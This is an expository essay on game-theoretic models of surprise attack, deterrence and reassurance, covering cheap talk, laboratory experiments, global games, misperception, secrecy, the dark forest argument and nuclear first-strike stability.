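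The talk works because the middle group identifies itself instead of saying "Dove". If it had said "Dove" and was going to attack, a leader whose c is 0.5 would face a 10 per cent chance of attack and an average loss of 0.6. He would attack too, and the fear would spread to gentler leaders. Once the middle group has identified itself, only 8 of every 98 doves are dangerous. His average loss from waiting falls to 0.49, just below his c, so he waits, and gentler leaders have even more reason to do the same.

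Members of the middle group say "Hawk" because they want to know what their rivals will do. They don't want to attack every rival, but they won't take a chance on one who may be lying. Saying "Hawk" usually leads to a fight, but it never leaves them waiting while the rival attacks. Two leaders who both say "Hawk" can trust each other, because an aggressor would have said "Dove" to catch his rival off guard.

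The theorem shows that if m is small enough, talk can bring the chance of peace as close to certainty as one likes, even where silence would mean certain war. This outcome is possible but not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which nobody believes what the other side says and everyone attacks. With the same numbers, there is also one in which about half of all leaders say "Hawk" and only about half of the pairs stay at peace.

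The incentives are also very weak. A leader with a c of 0.45 expects to lose 0.441 if he says "Hawk" and 0.442 if he says "Dove" and attacks. A government is unlikely to choose its words because of such a small difference.

Talk becomes less effective as aggression becomes more tempting. If m rises to one-seventh, so that about 3 per cent of leaders are aggressors, this scheme keeps at most half of the pairs at peace. It breaks down when m exceeds about 0.4, which makes about 8 per cent of leaders aggressors. Talk can succeed even when d is large, because it can relieve the fear of a heavy loss, but it can't remove the temptation to attack a peaceful rival. Baliga and Sjöström therefore warned that their result doesn't apply to wars in which the side that moves first expects to gain a lot.

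Even at its best, talk leaves some peaceful leaders exposed. No aggressor will admit to being one, so anyone who trusts conciliatory words will sometimes be wrong. Britain trusted Hitler in 1935, when a naval agreement limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, but he never meant to keep to it. Churchill's earlier offer of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was sincere, but Germany refused it. The two economists also count Ronald Reagan as a hawkish speaker because he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He later reached arms agreements with it, but the example fits less well because in their model harsh words bring peace only if the other side speaks harshly too.

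### Talk in the laboratory

In her doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) tested this game on 160 people at the University of Birmingham. She divided them into four groups of 40. Each person played once against an anonymous partner, choosing between "Option X" (attack) and "Option Y" (wait), with each point worth 50 pence. In two of the groups, partners could first send each other messages in their own words.

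Players had a 10 per cent chance of being aggressors, with a cost of 3, and a 40 per cent chance of being middling players, with a cost of 5.1. The rest were mild players, whose cost was 9 in two of the groups and 8 in the other two. Khan chose 8 to satisfy the multiplier condition, so that fear would spread to the mild players as well. The gain m was 5 and the loss d was 11.

| Players who attacked, out of 40 | Without messages | With messages |
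|---|---|---|
| Mild players' cost is 9 | 22 | 3 |
| Mild players' cost is 8 | 26 | 3 |

Messages greatly reduced the number of attacks. Since about four players in each group of 40 would be aggressors, three attacks is about as few as could be expected. The middling players, about 16 in each group, also had good reason to be nervous, because waiting earned them only 5 pence more than attacking if their partner waited and cost them almost £3 if their partner attacked. With messages, most of them must have waited.

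This is good evidence that talk helps, but it is little evidence about the odd scheme with hawks and doves. People wrote whatever they liked, and they may simply have promised to wait and kept their word. They were also students with a few pounds at stake, and armed states may be much more tempted to lie.

The evidence on the spread of fear is weaker. The rise from 22 attacks to 26 could easily be due to chance, and Khan suggested that people may not reason through enough steps for the spiral to take hold. But her test was weak, because theory doesn't clearly predict that a mild player with a cost of 8 will attack. If the aggressors and middling players all attack, he does exactly as well by waiting. Both groups made fairly close to 20 attacks, the number expected if the aggressors and middling players attacked and the mild ones waited.

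### Provocation by a third party

Talk can also make things worse if the speaker wants a fight, even when both leaders know he wants one. Baliga and Sjöström added an extremist from leader A's country, who enjoys aggression and knows A's cost. He can make one public statement or gesture, either hawkish or dovish, before the leaders act.

With m at 1, d at 4 and M at 5, they can't. The extremist provokes only when this will make A attack instead of wait, which requires A's c to be between about 2.7 and 3.4. If A is tougher than that, he will attack anyway, and if he is gentler, he will wait anyway and the provocation would only anger B. So when B sees a provocation, he can infer that A is about to attack, and B attacks too unless he is one of the 20 per cent who always wait. A attacks because he knows B will react this way.

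The extremist does harm even when he keeps quiet. B infers from his silence that A is not a leader whom a provocation would have pushed into attacking, and so is more likely to be tough enough to attack without one. This makes B more inclined to attack, which makes A more inclined to attack too. Overall, the extremist's presence cuts the share of pairs that stay at peace from 25 per cent to about 13 per cent.

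The two economists' example was Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which they said helped spark the second Palestinian uprising. They also considered the historian David Fromkin's argument that terrorists can always be defeated because their victims can refuse to react as the terrorists want. In the model, neither leader can safely refuse alone, because each expects the other to react.

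This result also depends on which game the leaders are playing. In a conflict that resembles the game of chicken, a hawkish outsider can't start a spiral of fear, but a pacifist can prevent a clash by persuading one side to back down.

Khan also tested provocation by letting a third person recommend an action to the players. More people attacked in some of the groups that received a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. She suggested that the players may have ignored the recommendations, which is also an equilibrium, or that waiting may have looked safe. The laboratory evidence therefore supports the prediction that talk can reduce attacks much better than the prediction that it can provoke them.

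### Proving peaceful intentions by taking a risk

A state that doubts another's words can judge it by its actions. Kydd developed the best-known model of this in an article in 2000 and a book in 2005. He studied whether two peaceful states that distrust each other can find a gesture that a hostile state wouldn't copy, such as cutting an army, passing up an easy conquest, or buying weapons that are useful mainly for defence.

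Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a simple form of the model in which two players meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate or cheat. In the second round, peaceful players like mutual cooperation best, while hostile players would rather cheat a partner who cooperates.

| | Peaceful player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
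| Player cheats a cooperating partner | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates and the partner cheats | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by a stake, s. If s is small, the first round is a minor test before the higher-stakes second round. Let t, for trust, be the chance that a player is peaceful.

If the first-round stake is too small, a hostile player will cooperate to win his partner's trust, and then cheat in the second round, when more is at stake. If it is too large, even a peaceful player won't risk cooperating. If it is between these levels, only peaceful players cooperate in the first round. Each player then knows whether the other is peaceful, and two peaceful players can cooperate fully in the second.

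Kydd's main result is that, however little the two sides trust each other, there is always some stake large enough to stop a hostile player from faking cooperation and small enough for a peaceful player to risk. Both types lose the same amount if a partner cheats them, but only the hostile type gives up a prize by cooperating, so the peaceful type is always willing to run a slightly greater risk. With these payoffs and t below one half, a hostile player won't fake cooperation if the stake s is above 2t, and a peaceful player will risk cooperating if s is below 2t / (1 − 2t).

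| Chance that the other is peaceful (t) | Smallest stake that deters faking | Largest stake a peaceful player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Every row has a suitable stake, but in the last one it has to be right to within about 2 per cent. Governments can't measure trust or stakes nearly that precisely. So although Kydd is right that a reassuring gesture always exists, two very distrustful states would need luck to find it.

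*Offensive realists*, among them John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, are more pessimistic. They argue that states can almost never be confident about each other's intentions and so have to assume the worst. In their view, a reassuring gesture is either so safe that a hostile state would make it too, or so dangerous that a peaceful state wouldn't dare. Kydd's model refutes this for perfectly rational states, because there is always a gesture risky enough to deter a hostile state but safe enough for a peaceful one. Yoder and Haynes accepted the refutation but wondered whether real people might still behave as offensive realists expect.

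### Reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each, with new random pairs for each game, and collected 8,046 observations. The computer made each player peaceful or hostile and told both players the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The stake in the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2. In the second round, a peaceful player earned $1 if both cooperated, 33 cents if both cheated, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who cheated.

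After the first round, the players guessed whether their partner was peaceful and said how confident they were, earning 50 cents if the guess was right. Their answers let the experimenters see whether a cooperative move had changed anyone's mind.

People responded to the stakes as Kydd's theory predicts. When the stake was 0.2, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was peaceful. When the stake was 2, they made nearly 85 per cent of those moves, but they also cooperated less often. Players trusted cooperation more when it had been riskier. Two peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stake was in the middle of the range.

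However, players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Two peaceful players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stake and trust. At the best stake, they did so only slightly more than 40 per cent of the time on average across all levels of trust, and 54 per cent of the time when trust was high. When trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes.

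Much of this caution cost the players money. When a peaceful player would have done better to cooperate in the first round, given how the others actually behaved, 43 per cent of choices were to cheat. With high trust and a stake of 0.6, cooperating earned 91 cents on average and cheating earned 65.

Some of these players may have disliked risk, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they also judged their partners less accurately. In situations where first-round cooperation should have been a reliable sign of peaceful motives, Yoder and Haynes found that the peaceful players who had cheated guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who had cooperated. The players who had cheated also raised their trust by less when they saw a partner cooperate. Lack of practice doesn't seem to have been the problem, since players didn't change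 their behaviour much as a session went on.

These results only partly support the pessimists. Many players took the risk, so the situation doesn't force everyone to assume the worst, but a minority who do can make cooperation riskier for everyone else. Experienced officials might judge signals better than students do, though their stakes would also be much higher than a dollar.

Khan's players kept the peace far more often than Yoder and Haynes's, but this doesn't show that words work better than risky gestures. A partner in Khan's experiment had a 90 per cent chance of not being an aggressor, while the chance of a peaceful partner in Yoder and Haynes's was never above 67 per cent. Yoder and Haynes's players also couldn't talk. Governments can make a gesture and say what it means at the same time, which neither experiment allowed.

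## What each side knows about the other's weapons and beliefs

The leaders in these models doubt each other's motives, but they know exactly how much they would lose in an attack. Real rivals may also be unsure what weapons the other side has and what weapons the other side thinks they have. More knowledge may or may not calm them, depending on what they learn.

A householder who discovers that a burglar has a gun gains a reason to shoot. If neither man knew the other was armed, neither would have that reason, so knowing that a destructive option exists can create the danger. Ignorance protects them only while it is nearly complete, because when losing to a surprise attack would be catastrophic, even a slight suspicion that the other man has a gun and means to use it is reason enough to shoot.

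Learning how strong a rival's destructive option is can either increase or reduce the pressure to strike first. A burglar who finds out that the householder is wearing body armour has less reason to shoot first, because his shot probably won't stop the householder from shooting back. If he learns instead that the householder's gun takes ten seconds to load, he has more reason to shoot first.

More knowledge about each other's beliefs generally helps the two men, but complete safety can require an absurd amount of it.

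### Messages that might not arrive

Suppose two hostile armies would both like to pull back from a border at dawn, but an army that pulls back alone faces disaster. The first commander proposes the plan by radio, but the message may not get through, so he waits for a reply. The second commander replies, but doesn't know whether his reply got through. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, because in their version two generals are trying to attack a common enemy together.

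Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned the problem into a game in which computers automatically send messages and confirmations until one is lost. A commander who has received nothing stays where he is. The other commander, who has sent one message and heard nothing back, knows that either his message or the reply was lost. If one message in a hundred is lost, the chance that it was his is 50.25 per cent, slightly more than half because the reply could be lost only if his message had arrived. He stays too if pulling back alone would harm him more than a joint withdrawal would benefit him. A commander who has received one message and had no answer to his reply therefore also has a reason to stay, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so the armies stay put even if fifty get through.

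Hardly anyone would behave like this. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) argues that it would be rational to coordinate in such situations, and that the models go wrong by assuming it is common knowledge that both sides are rational. If each commander thinks the other might go ahead after a few confirmations, the chain of reasoning can fail. So the game is a poor forecast of what two armies would do, but it shows how far mutual knowledge can fall short of common knowledge.

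### Small errors in judging the situation

Rivals can lose common knowledge in a more ordinary way if each forms its own, slightly inaccurate, estimate of what peace is worth. Economists call a game with this kind of private error a *global game*. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with an example about two investors. The version below replaces investing with waiting. The table shows one side's payoffs, where v is the value of peace.

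| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Side waits** | v | v − 1 |
| **Side attacks** | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, waiting is better if v is above 1 and attacking is better if v is below 0. If v is between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt.

Now suppose each side's estimate of v is typically off by about 0.1. A side whose estimate is below 0 attacks. A side whose estimate is 0.1 would like to wait, but there is a 24 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is below 0. Waiting would therefore lose 0.14 on average, so it attacks too, as does any side whose estimate is below about 0.15. Its rival can work this out, which raises the cutoff to about 0.25, then 0.31, and so on.

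Confidence spreads from the other end in the same way. A side whose estimate is above 1 waits, which makes it safe for a side above 0.85 to wait, which in turn makes it safe for one above 0.75, and then for one above 0.69. The two processes meet at 0.5. A side whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees a 50 per cent chance of attack.

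Better information doesn't move the meeting point. If the errors were a tenth as large, the reasoning would take more steps but still end at 0.5. If the true value of peace is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both sides know that peace is better than war, and each is nearly certain that the other knows it, yet both attack. This spiral requires only a remote possibility that attacking would be best whatever the other side did, whereas the earlier one required a fair number of leaders at every level of hostility.

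In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved the general result for games with two players and two choices. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players end up at the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the safer one to play when unsure what the other side will do. In a symmetric game, according to Yildiz's MIT lecture notes, *Global Games*, this is the equilibrium where each player's choice is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice.

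In Schelling's attack game, whether it is better to strike first depends on the harm from a surprise attack. Peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0, while the victim of a surprise attack loses D. If the rival is equally likely to wait or attack, attacking is worth 0.25 on average and waiting is worth (1 − D) / 2, so attacking is better when D is greater than 0.5.

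| Loss from being surprised (D) | Average value of waiting | Average value of attacking | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.25 | Attack |
| 9.5 | −4.25 | 0.25 | Attack |

Schelling set D at 0.5, exactly the threshold above which attack is the safer bet. Above that threshold, mutual peace is still an equilibrium and still the best outcome for both sides. If the payoffs are common knowledge, the two sides might keep the peace even when D is 9.5, but they can't if each side's information about the payoffs contains small private errors.

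There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Baliga and Sjöström objected that when the errors vanish, each side becomes almost certain of the other's payoffs, which is implausible for most real conflicts. Second, Morris and Shin's players start with no shared view of v. Yildiz points out that if they start with a fairly precise shared view, the cutoff can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two sides that have both long believed peace to be valuable may therefore keep the peace even when their estimates of v are well below 0.5. Public information matters for the same reason, because each side knows the other has heard it too.

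### When more weapons help and when they hurt

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) uses a global game to study whether weapons keep the peace. Two armed groups repeatedly choose whether to attack. Both benefit from peace until either attacks and war begins, but each can only estimate how large those benefits are.

The model separates two reasons for attacking. The *predatory motive* is a group's gain from attacking a peaceful rival, which equals the value of a successful surprise attack (F) minus the value of lasting peace (V). The *pre-emptive motive* is its gain from attacking a rival that is also attacking, which equals the value of a simultaneous attack (W) minus the value of suffering a surprise attack (S).

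When everyone knows what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace is possible if V is at least F. When each group has its own estimate, even a very good one, two equally armed groups can keep the peace only if

V > F + W − S.

More weapons make war worse for everybody, including a successful attacker, so F falls, which helps to keep the peace. But more weapons may also make a surprise attack much worse for the victim, which widens the gap between W and S and adds to the pressure to strike first. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

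| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Value peace must reach with common knowledge | Value it must exceed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Machine guns | 5 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 11 |
| Large nuclear arsenals | −48 | −49 | −50 | −48 | −47 |

In the model, if lasting peace is worth 10, groups with private estimates stay at peace when they have spears or nuclear weapons but fight when they have machine guns. The two economists wanted to explain this pattern. Many scholars credit nuclear weapons with preventing a direct clash between the superpowers, and many blame cheap automatic rifles for prolonging civil wars in Africa. The most dangerous weapons in the model let whoever strikes first do far more damage than the victim can do in return.

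The comparison between rifles and nuclear weapons is only suggestive, because African civil wars and the Cold War differed in many other ways. The favourable result for nuclear weapons also assumes that once arsenals are large enough, it hardly matters who fires first. That assumption would fail if a surprise attack could destroy most of the victim's arsenal.

Fear of a surprise attack also changes the effect of unequal strength. When the two sides have common knowledge, inequality only makes war more likely, because it tempts the stronger side to attack. When they lack it, inequality can make war less likely, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side would gain little by launching one. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. Late peacekeeping can also make war more or less likely in the model, because a promise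 to stop a war after a year reduces the losses a side risks by starting one but also makes a surprise attack less frightening.

Defensive weapons can also protect an attacker from retaliation. In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) considered the missile defences that the United States began to deploy in 2002, which Russia and China later condemned as destabilising. They found that building such defences on one side can be helpful or harmful, but is usually harmful if both sides care enough about the future. The defences reduce the fear of surprise only at the start of a war, but they help an attacker for as long as the war lasts. An alliance that helps its members only when someone else attacks them first avoids this problem, but the allies must be able to tell who started the war.

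### Misreadings that last

Rivals may also disagree about what has already happened between them. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a serious escalation. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) defines the three terms in its title. *Mistrust* is doubt about the other side's preferences or capabilities. *Misperception* is an imperfect view of what the other side did. *Misunderstanding* is doubt about what the other side has seen, or how much it trusts you now.

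In their model, two sides meet round after round and take turns to move first. A peaceful move sometimes looks aggressive, and either side may be incurably aggressive. Suppose the payoffs are Schelling's with D at 1, each side initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is incurably aggressive, and one peaceful move in twenty looks aggressive. A side will then open peacefully as long as it puts that chance below about 47 per cent.

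Two peaceful sides are certain to reach lasting peace eventually if both can see when either misreads the other's move. The side whose move looked aggressive understands why its rival is hostile and keeps making peaceful moves until the rival reads one correctly.

The outcome is very different if each side knows only what it has seen. Suppose A opens peacefully but B sees aggression. B's suspicion jumps to 83 per cent, so it attacks when its turn comes. A doesn't know that B misread the first move, so A's suspicion rises to 72 per cent and it attacks too. A frightened side and an incurable one then behave in the same way, so neither side learns anything from the other's attacks and the fighting never ends.

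So misunderstanding turns a misperception into lasting conflict. If each new generation also knows only the other side's latest move, the conflict comes in cycles. When the war could have begun by accident in any of many rounds, its continuation is weak evidence of the enemy's character. Eventually the evidence is so weak that a peaceful side will risk a fresh start. With these numbers, that happens every seven rounds.

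If the share of peaceful moves that look aggressive falls from five in a hundred to one in a hundred, the share of rounds with some fighting between two peaceful sides falls only from 18 per cent to about 14 per cent. The drop is small because an apparent attack becomes much stronger evidence of bad intentions when misreadings are rare, and the fresh start then comes only every 30 rounds. As misreadings become rarer still, the share of rounds with fighting approaches 13 per cent.

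Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main example of a cycle is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902. After four decades of relative calm, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. The Conservatives saw the riots as a Liberal move against them, and a much larger war followed. It led to a 1957 power-sharing agreement negotiated by hard-liners. This fits the idea that peace can return without either side softening, but the parties also feared losing power permanently, which is a different cause of war.

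The permanent trap is a less robust result than the cycles. The players in this model care only about the current round, so they never make a peaceful move just to learn how the other side will respond. A government that cared about the future might accept a loss to find out.

### Openness and secrecy

If private misreadings are harmful, rivals should want to show each other more. President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal of 1955 would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's military sites. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggested that each country let the other build observation posts on its soil, to make up for the limited range of radar. He noted that ancient despots who hated each other had deliberately exchanged spies so that each would get authentic information. Rivals who don't trust each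 other can still make such arrangements, provided they share an interest in avoiding surprise attack.

A weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but an American bomber sets out before the Soviets have told anyone about the machine.

Secrecy can protect weapons because an attacker can't destroy what it can't find. Schelling saw that the same satellite might warn a defender of an attack or give the attacker a list of targets, and that its role might change within a year. He thought rivals might agree to give up some kinds of surveillance so that both could hide missiles on their railways. They might also ban tests that would show how well a missile could destroy an underground launch site, leaving both sides too unsure to try. Secrecy is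 partly compatible with openness, since a government can show how many missiles it has without showing where they are.

Secrecy about whether a country has any weapons is harder to justify, but Baliga and Sjöström found a situation in which it prevents war. A small country runs a weapons programme that may or may not succeed, and only its leader learns the result. He can prove the result to a major power by displaying the weapons or letting inspectors confirm that there are none. The major power then decides whether to attack.

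If everyone knows that the major power is fearful and would attack only to remove a threat, an unarmed country will invite inspectors, and a country that refuses them will in effect admit that it has weapons. If everyone knows that the major power is greedy and wants the country's oil, an armed country will display its weapons, and a country that shows none will be assumed to have none. In both cases, the major power learns whether the country is armed.

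Silence can protect the small country when it doesn't know which kind of power it faces. Suppose a greedy power attacks if it puts the chance that the country is armed below 30 per cent, and a fearful one attacks if it puts the chance above 60 per cent. A country that keeps the chance between those figures and reveals nothing is safe from both. Compulsory inspections would end this safety by exposing an armed country to attack by the fearful power and an unarmed one to attack by the greedy power. The country might then expand its programme to deter the greedy power.

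If the two figures were reversed, there would be no safe range, because any doubt strong enough to deter an attack motivated by greed would also be strong enough to provoke one motivated by fear. Saddam Hussein's Iraq may have been in that position. It had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but none by the end of the decade, and Saddam was not open about this at either time. The United States invaded in 2003 with the stated aim of disarming him. The argument for ambiguity also assumes that the small country can judge both limits, and it does not support secrecy when the other side is known to be motivated by fear.

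### When being found is the danger

Secrecy matters most in an argument about civilisations on different stars, from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). In the novel, every civilisation wants above all to survive, and all of them keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. They are too far apart to establish each other's intentions, and a backward one may make a sudden technological leap. Each civilisation should therefore stay hidden and immediately destroy any other it detects. Much of this reasoning is preventive, since the victim may have no weapons yet and may not know that the attacker exists.

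Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, tested how far the argument depends on the possible presence of other parties. Ten of the 16 earlier treatments he examined assume that all the players are known. He assumed instead that nobody can be sure of having found everyone nearby, and that a hidden party may notice a strike and respond to it. His agent's only goal is to survive as long as possible, and it can strike the party it has found, cooperate with it or do neither.

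Suppose the agent has found an aggressor that is certain to attack it. In each period, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving other dangers. The aggressor's attack is 99 per cent likely to kill the agent, and the agent's own strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the aggressor. Over three periods, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking looks clearly better.

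But holding back is better if a hidden third party is about to destroy the aggressor anyway, and would then protect an agent that had held back but attack one that had struck. Dam proved that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice, whatever else the agent believes about hidden parties, only if the agent puts the chance of one of them acting at 44.5 per cent or less. With four more periods to consider, the limit is 39.8 per cent, and over about 200 periods it is 3.9 per cent. If a hidden party could be close enough to respond quickly, the limit is below 50 per cent for every course of action, including doing nothing.

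This objection to striking first is weaker than it may appear. Above the limit, some possible belief about hidden parties favours another course, but the agent may have good reason to reject that belief. For example, the belief that a third party reliably rewards restraint and punishes aggression may be wishful thinking. The result also doesn't apply to an agent that knows every alternative to striking would destroy it. Still, Dam shows that nobody can justify the strike from facts about the target alone.

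The dark forest argument also holds only if a strike is likely to succeed and unlikely to give away the attacker's position. Dam reports a proof by Ou, also from 2026, that a strike becomes less worthwhile as more third parties may see it.

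## Why forces that survive an attack reduce the pressure to strike

The dark forest argument depends on the assumption that the victim of a strike can't hit back. Nuclear states have spent heavily to make sure that they can, which reduces the pressure to strike first.

In Schelling's game, if both sides' forces are vulnerable, whoever strikes first destroys the other's weapons and escapes almost unharmed. But if both have second-strike forces, the attacker suffers nearly as much as the victim.

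| | Vulnerable forces | Second-strike forces |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 | 1 |
| Striking first | 0.5 | −9 |
| Simultaneous attack | 0 | −9.3 |
| Being struck first | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Highest chance of attack at which waiting is still better | 5% | 98% |

With second-strike forces, a side that attacks a peaceful rival by mistake lowers its payoff from 1 to −9, a loss of 10. A side that wrongly waits gets −9.5 instead of −9.3, a loss of only 0.2. By Schelling's ratio of these two losses, striking first is the better choice only if the rival is more than about 98 per cent likely to strike.

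The victim of a surprise attack does equally badly in both columns, so the horror of being attacked can't explain the difference. More destructive power doesn't always make people more careful, either. If every loss were ten times greater, the limit would stay at about 98 per cent with second-strike forces but fall from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent with vulnerable forces.

Schelling saw that a side can gain from its enemy's safety, because a secure enemy has less reason to strike early. Officials did not always agree. Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, recalled in a 2008 memoir published by RAND that in about 1985 a government working group complained that one of his arms control proposals "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviets to make their nuclear forces less vulnerable. The group dropped the complaint only after vigorous protest.

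### Striking first and striking second

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958) distinguishes between a capability to strike first, which is what a force can do when it is intact, and a capability to strike second, which is what it can still do after an enemy has attacked it. Only the capability to strike second deters a surprise attack. Many politicians and strategists in the late 1950s believed that nuclear weapons had made a general war almost impossible, but Wohlstetter thought this view was far too optimistic.

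The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even with the bombers in strong shelters at ten separate places, he put the chance of one surviving such a large attack at about one in a million.

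He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its commanders must make the decision to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel.
5. It must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. It must destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters or moved people out of the cities.

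A weapon with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles has only a 33 per cent chance of clearing them all. The attacker can also choose when to strike and look for the hurdle where the defender is weakest. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but that it would take about 60 if the city had strong ones.

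Spreading bombers out helped less than people hoped. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated the attacker's cost advantage at no less than ten to one.

He was especially doubtful about Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles that the United States planned to station in Europe in answer to Soviet rockets. They would be so close to Soviet bases that they would have very little warning of an attack, and crews couldn't keep them filled for long with the liquid oxygen they needed for launch. Such missiles would add a good deal to an American first strike but little to a retaliatory one. A Soviet leader who noticed this would have had reason to fear the missiles and would have been able to destroy them.

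Wohlstetter listed this kind of fear, along with defeat in a smaller war and revolt in Eastern Europe, among the dangers that might make a surprise attack seem to Soviet leaders like the smaller risk. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, a 1960 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he added that a force able to blunt an enemy's attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless its owner also had a very strong second-strike capability.

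His view of the Soviet threat was too pessimistic. By 1961, the Americans knew from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. But he was right that a government can learn little about deterrence by counting weapons before a war.

### Submarines and multiple warheads

Submarines are especially easy to hide. Wohlstetter recognised this advantage in the Polaris missile submarine, which was still in development. But he worried that an enemy might jam its communications or destroy the headquarters that would send the order to fire. A missile on a truck or train gets some of the same protection by moving, because the attacker's information about its position soon goes out of date.

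This protection depends on where the weapons are when the attack comes. Kent ranked targets by how much retaliation an attacker could prevent for each warhead it used. Submarines in port came first, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in underground silos. The lowest-ranked targets were areas of sea or sky that might contain submarines or bombers. These were such poor targets that an attacker might do better to save its warheads.

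Silos gave good protection while missiles were inaccurate and carried one warhead each. Suppose two sides each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker that fires all its missiles can expect to destroy 70, which leaves the victim with 30 and the attacker with none.

If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each silo by firing only 20 missiles, and can expect to destroy 91 of the victim's 100 missiles. That leaves the victim with 90 warheads and the attacker with 800. Multiple warheads make each missile both a better weapon against silos and a more valuable target, so both sides have more reason to fire early.

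In the usual account, which *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) sets out, arms control theorists of the 1960s wanted treaties to limit the weapons best able to destroy the other side's nuclear forces and to allow forces that could survive an attack. START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but it never took effect.

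### Why a shield can make an attacker bolder

The theorists also wanted to limit missile defences, because a defence can protect its owner mainly if the owner attacks first. A defence that can stop 100 warheads is almost useless against a thousand arriving together, but it could stop all 90 of the warheads that a victim has left after a first strike.

Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk analyzed a more realistic case in 1986, after President Reagan had proposed a nationwide missile defense. In their case, the United States had 5,000 missile warheads, 3,000 of them on submarines at sea, and the Soviet Union had 7,000, 1,000 of them at sea. Each side could shoot down 3,800 incoming warheads.

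| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate warheads fired at silos | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Warheads that get through | 1,200 | 0 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 3,800 | 7,000 |
| Warheads that get through in retaliation | 0 | 3,200 |

By attacking first, the Soviet Union would escape missile retaliation completely. If it waited, the Americans could fire all 5,000 of their warheads at it, and 1,200 would get through. Kent called this "conditional survival", because a country survives only if it strikes first. If there had been no defences, the 3,000 American warheads at sea would have made such an attack hopeless.

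The example leaves out bombers, which a missile shield can't stop. Kent thought the United States would have to rely heavily on them if both sides built defences. He also found that the danger disappears if both shields are good enough to stop a full first strike. But two countries that start with no defences have to pass through the dangerous middle range to reach that point.

### Putting a number on stability

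Kent wanted a number that would let officials compare one set of forces with another. He and David Thaler published his index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* in 1989. The index covers only weapons and their readiness. Kent reserved the term "crisis stability" for a broader condition that also depends on stress, bad information and misjudged intentions, which he didn't think anyone could measure.

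He began with the cost of a nuclear war to one side. Let D be the share of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. Then

cost = D (own) + 0.3 × (1 − D (rival)).

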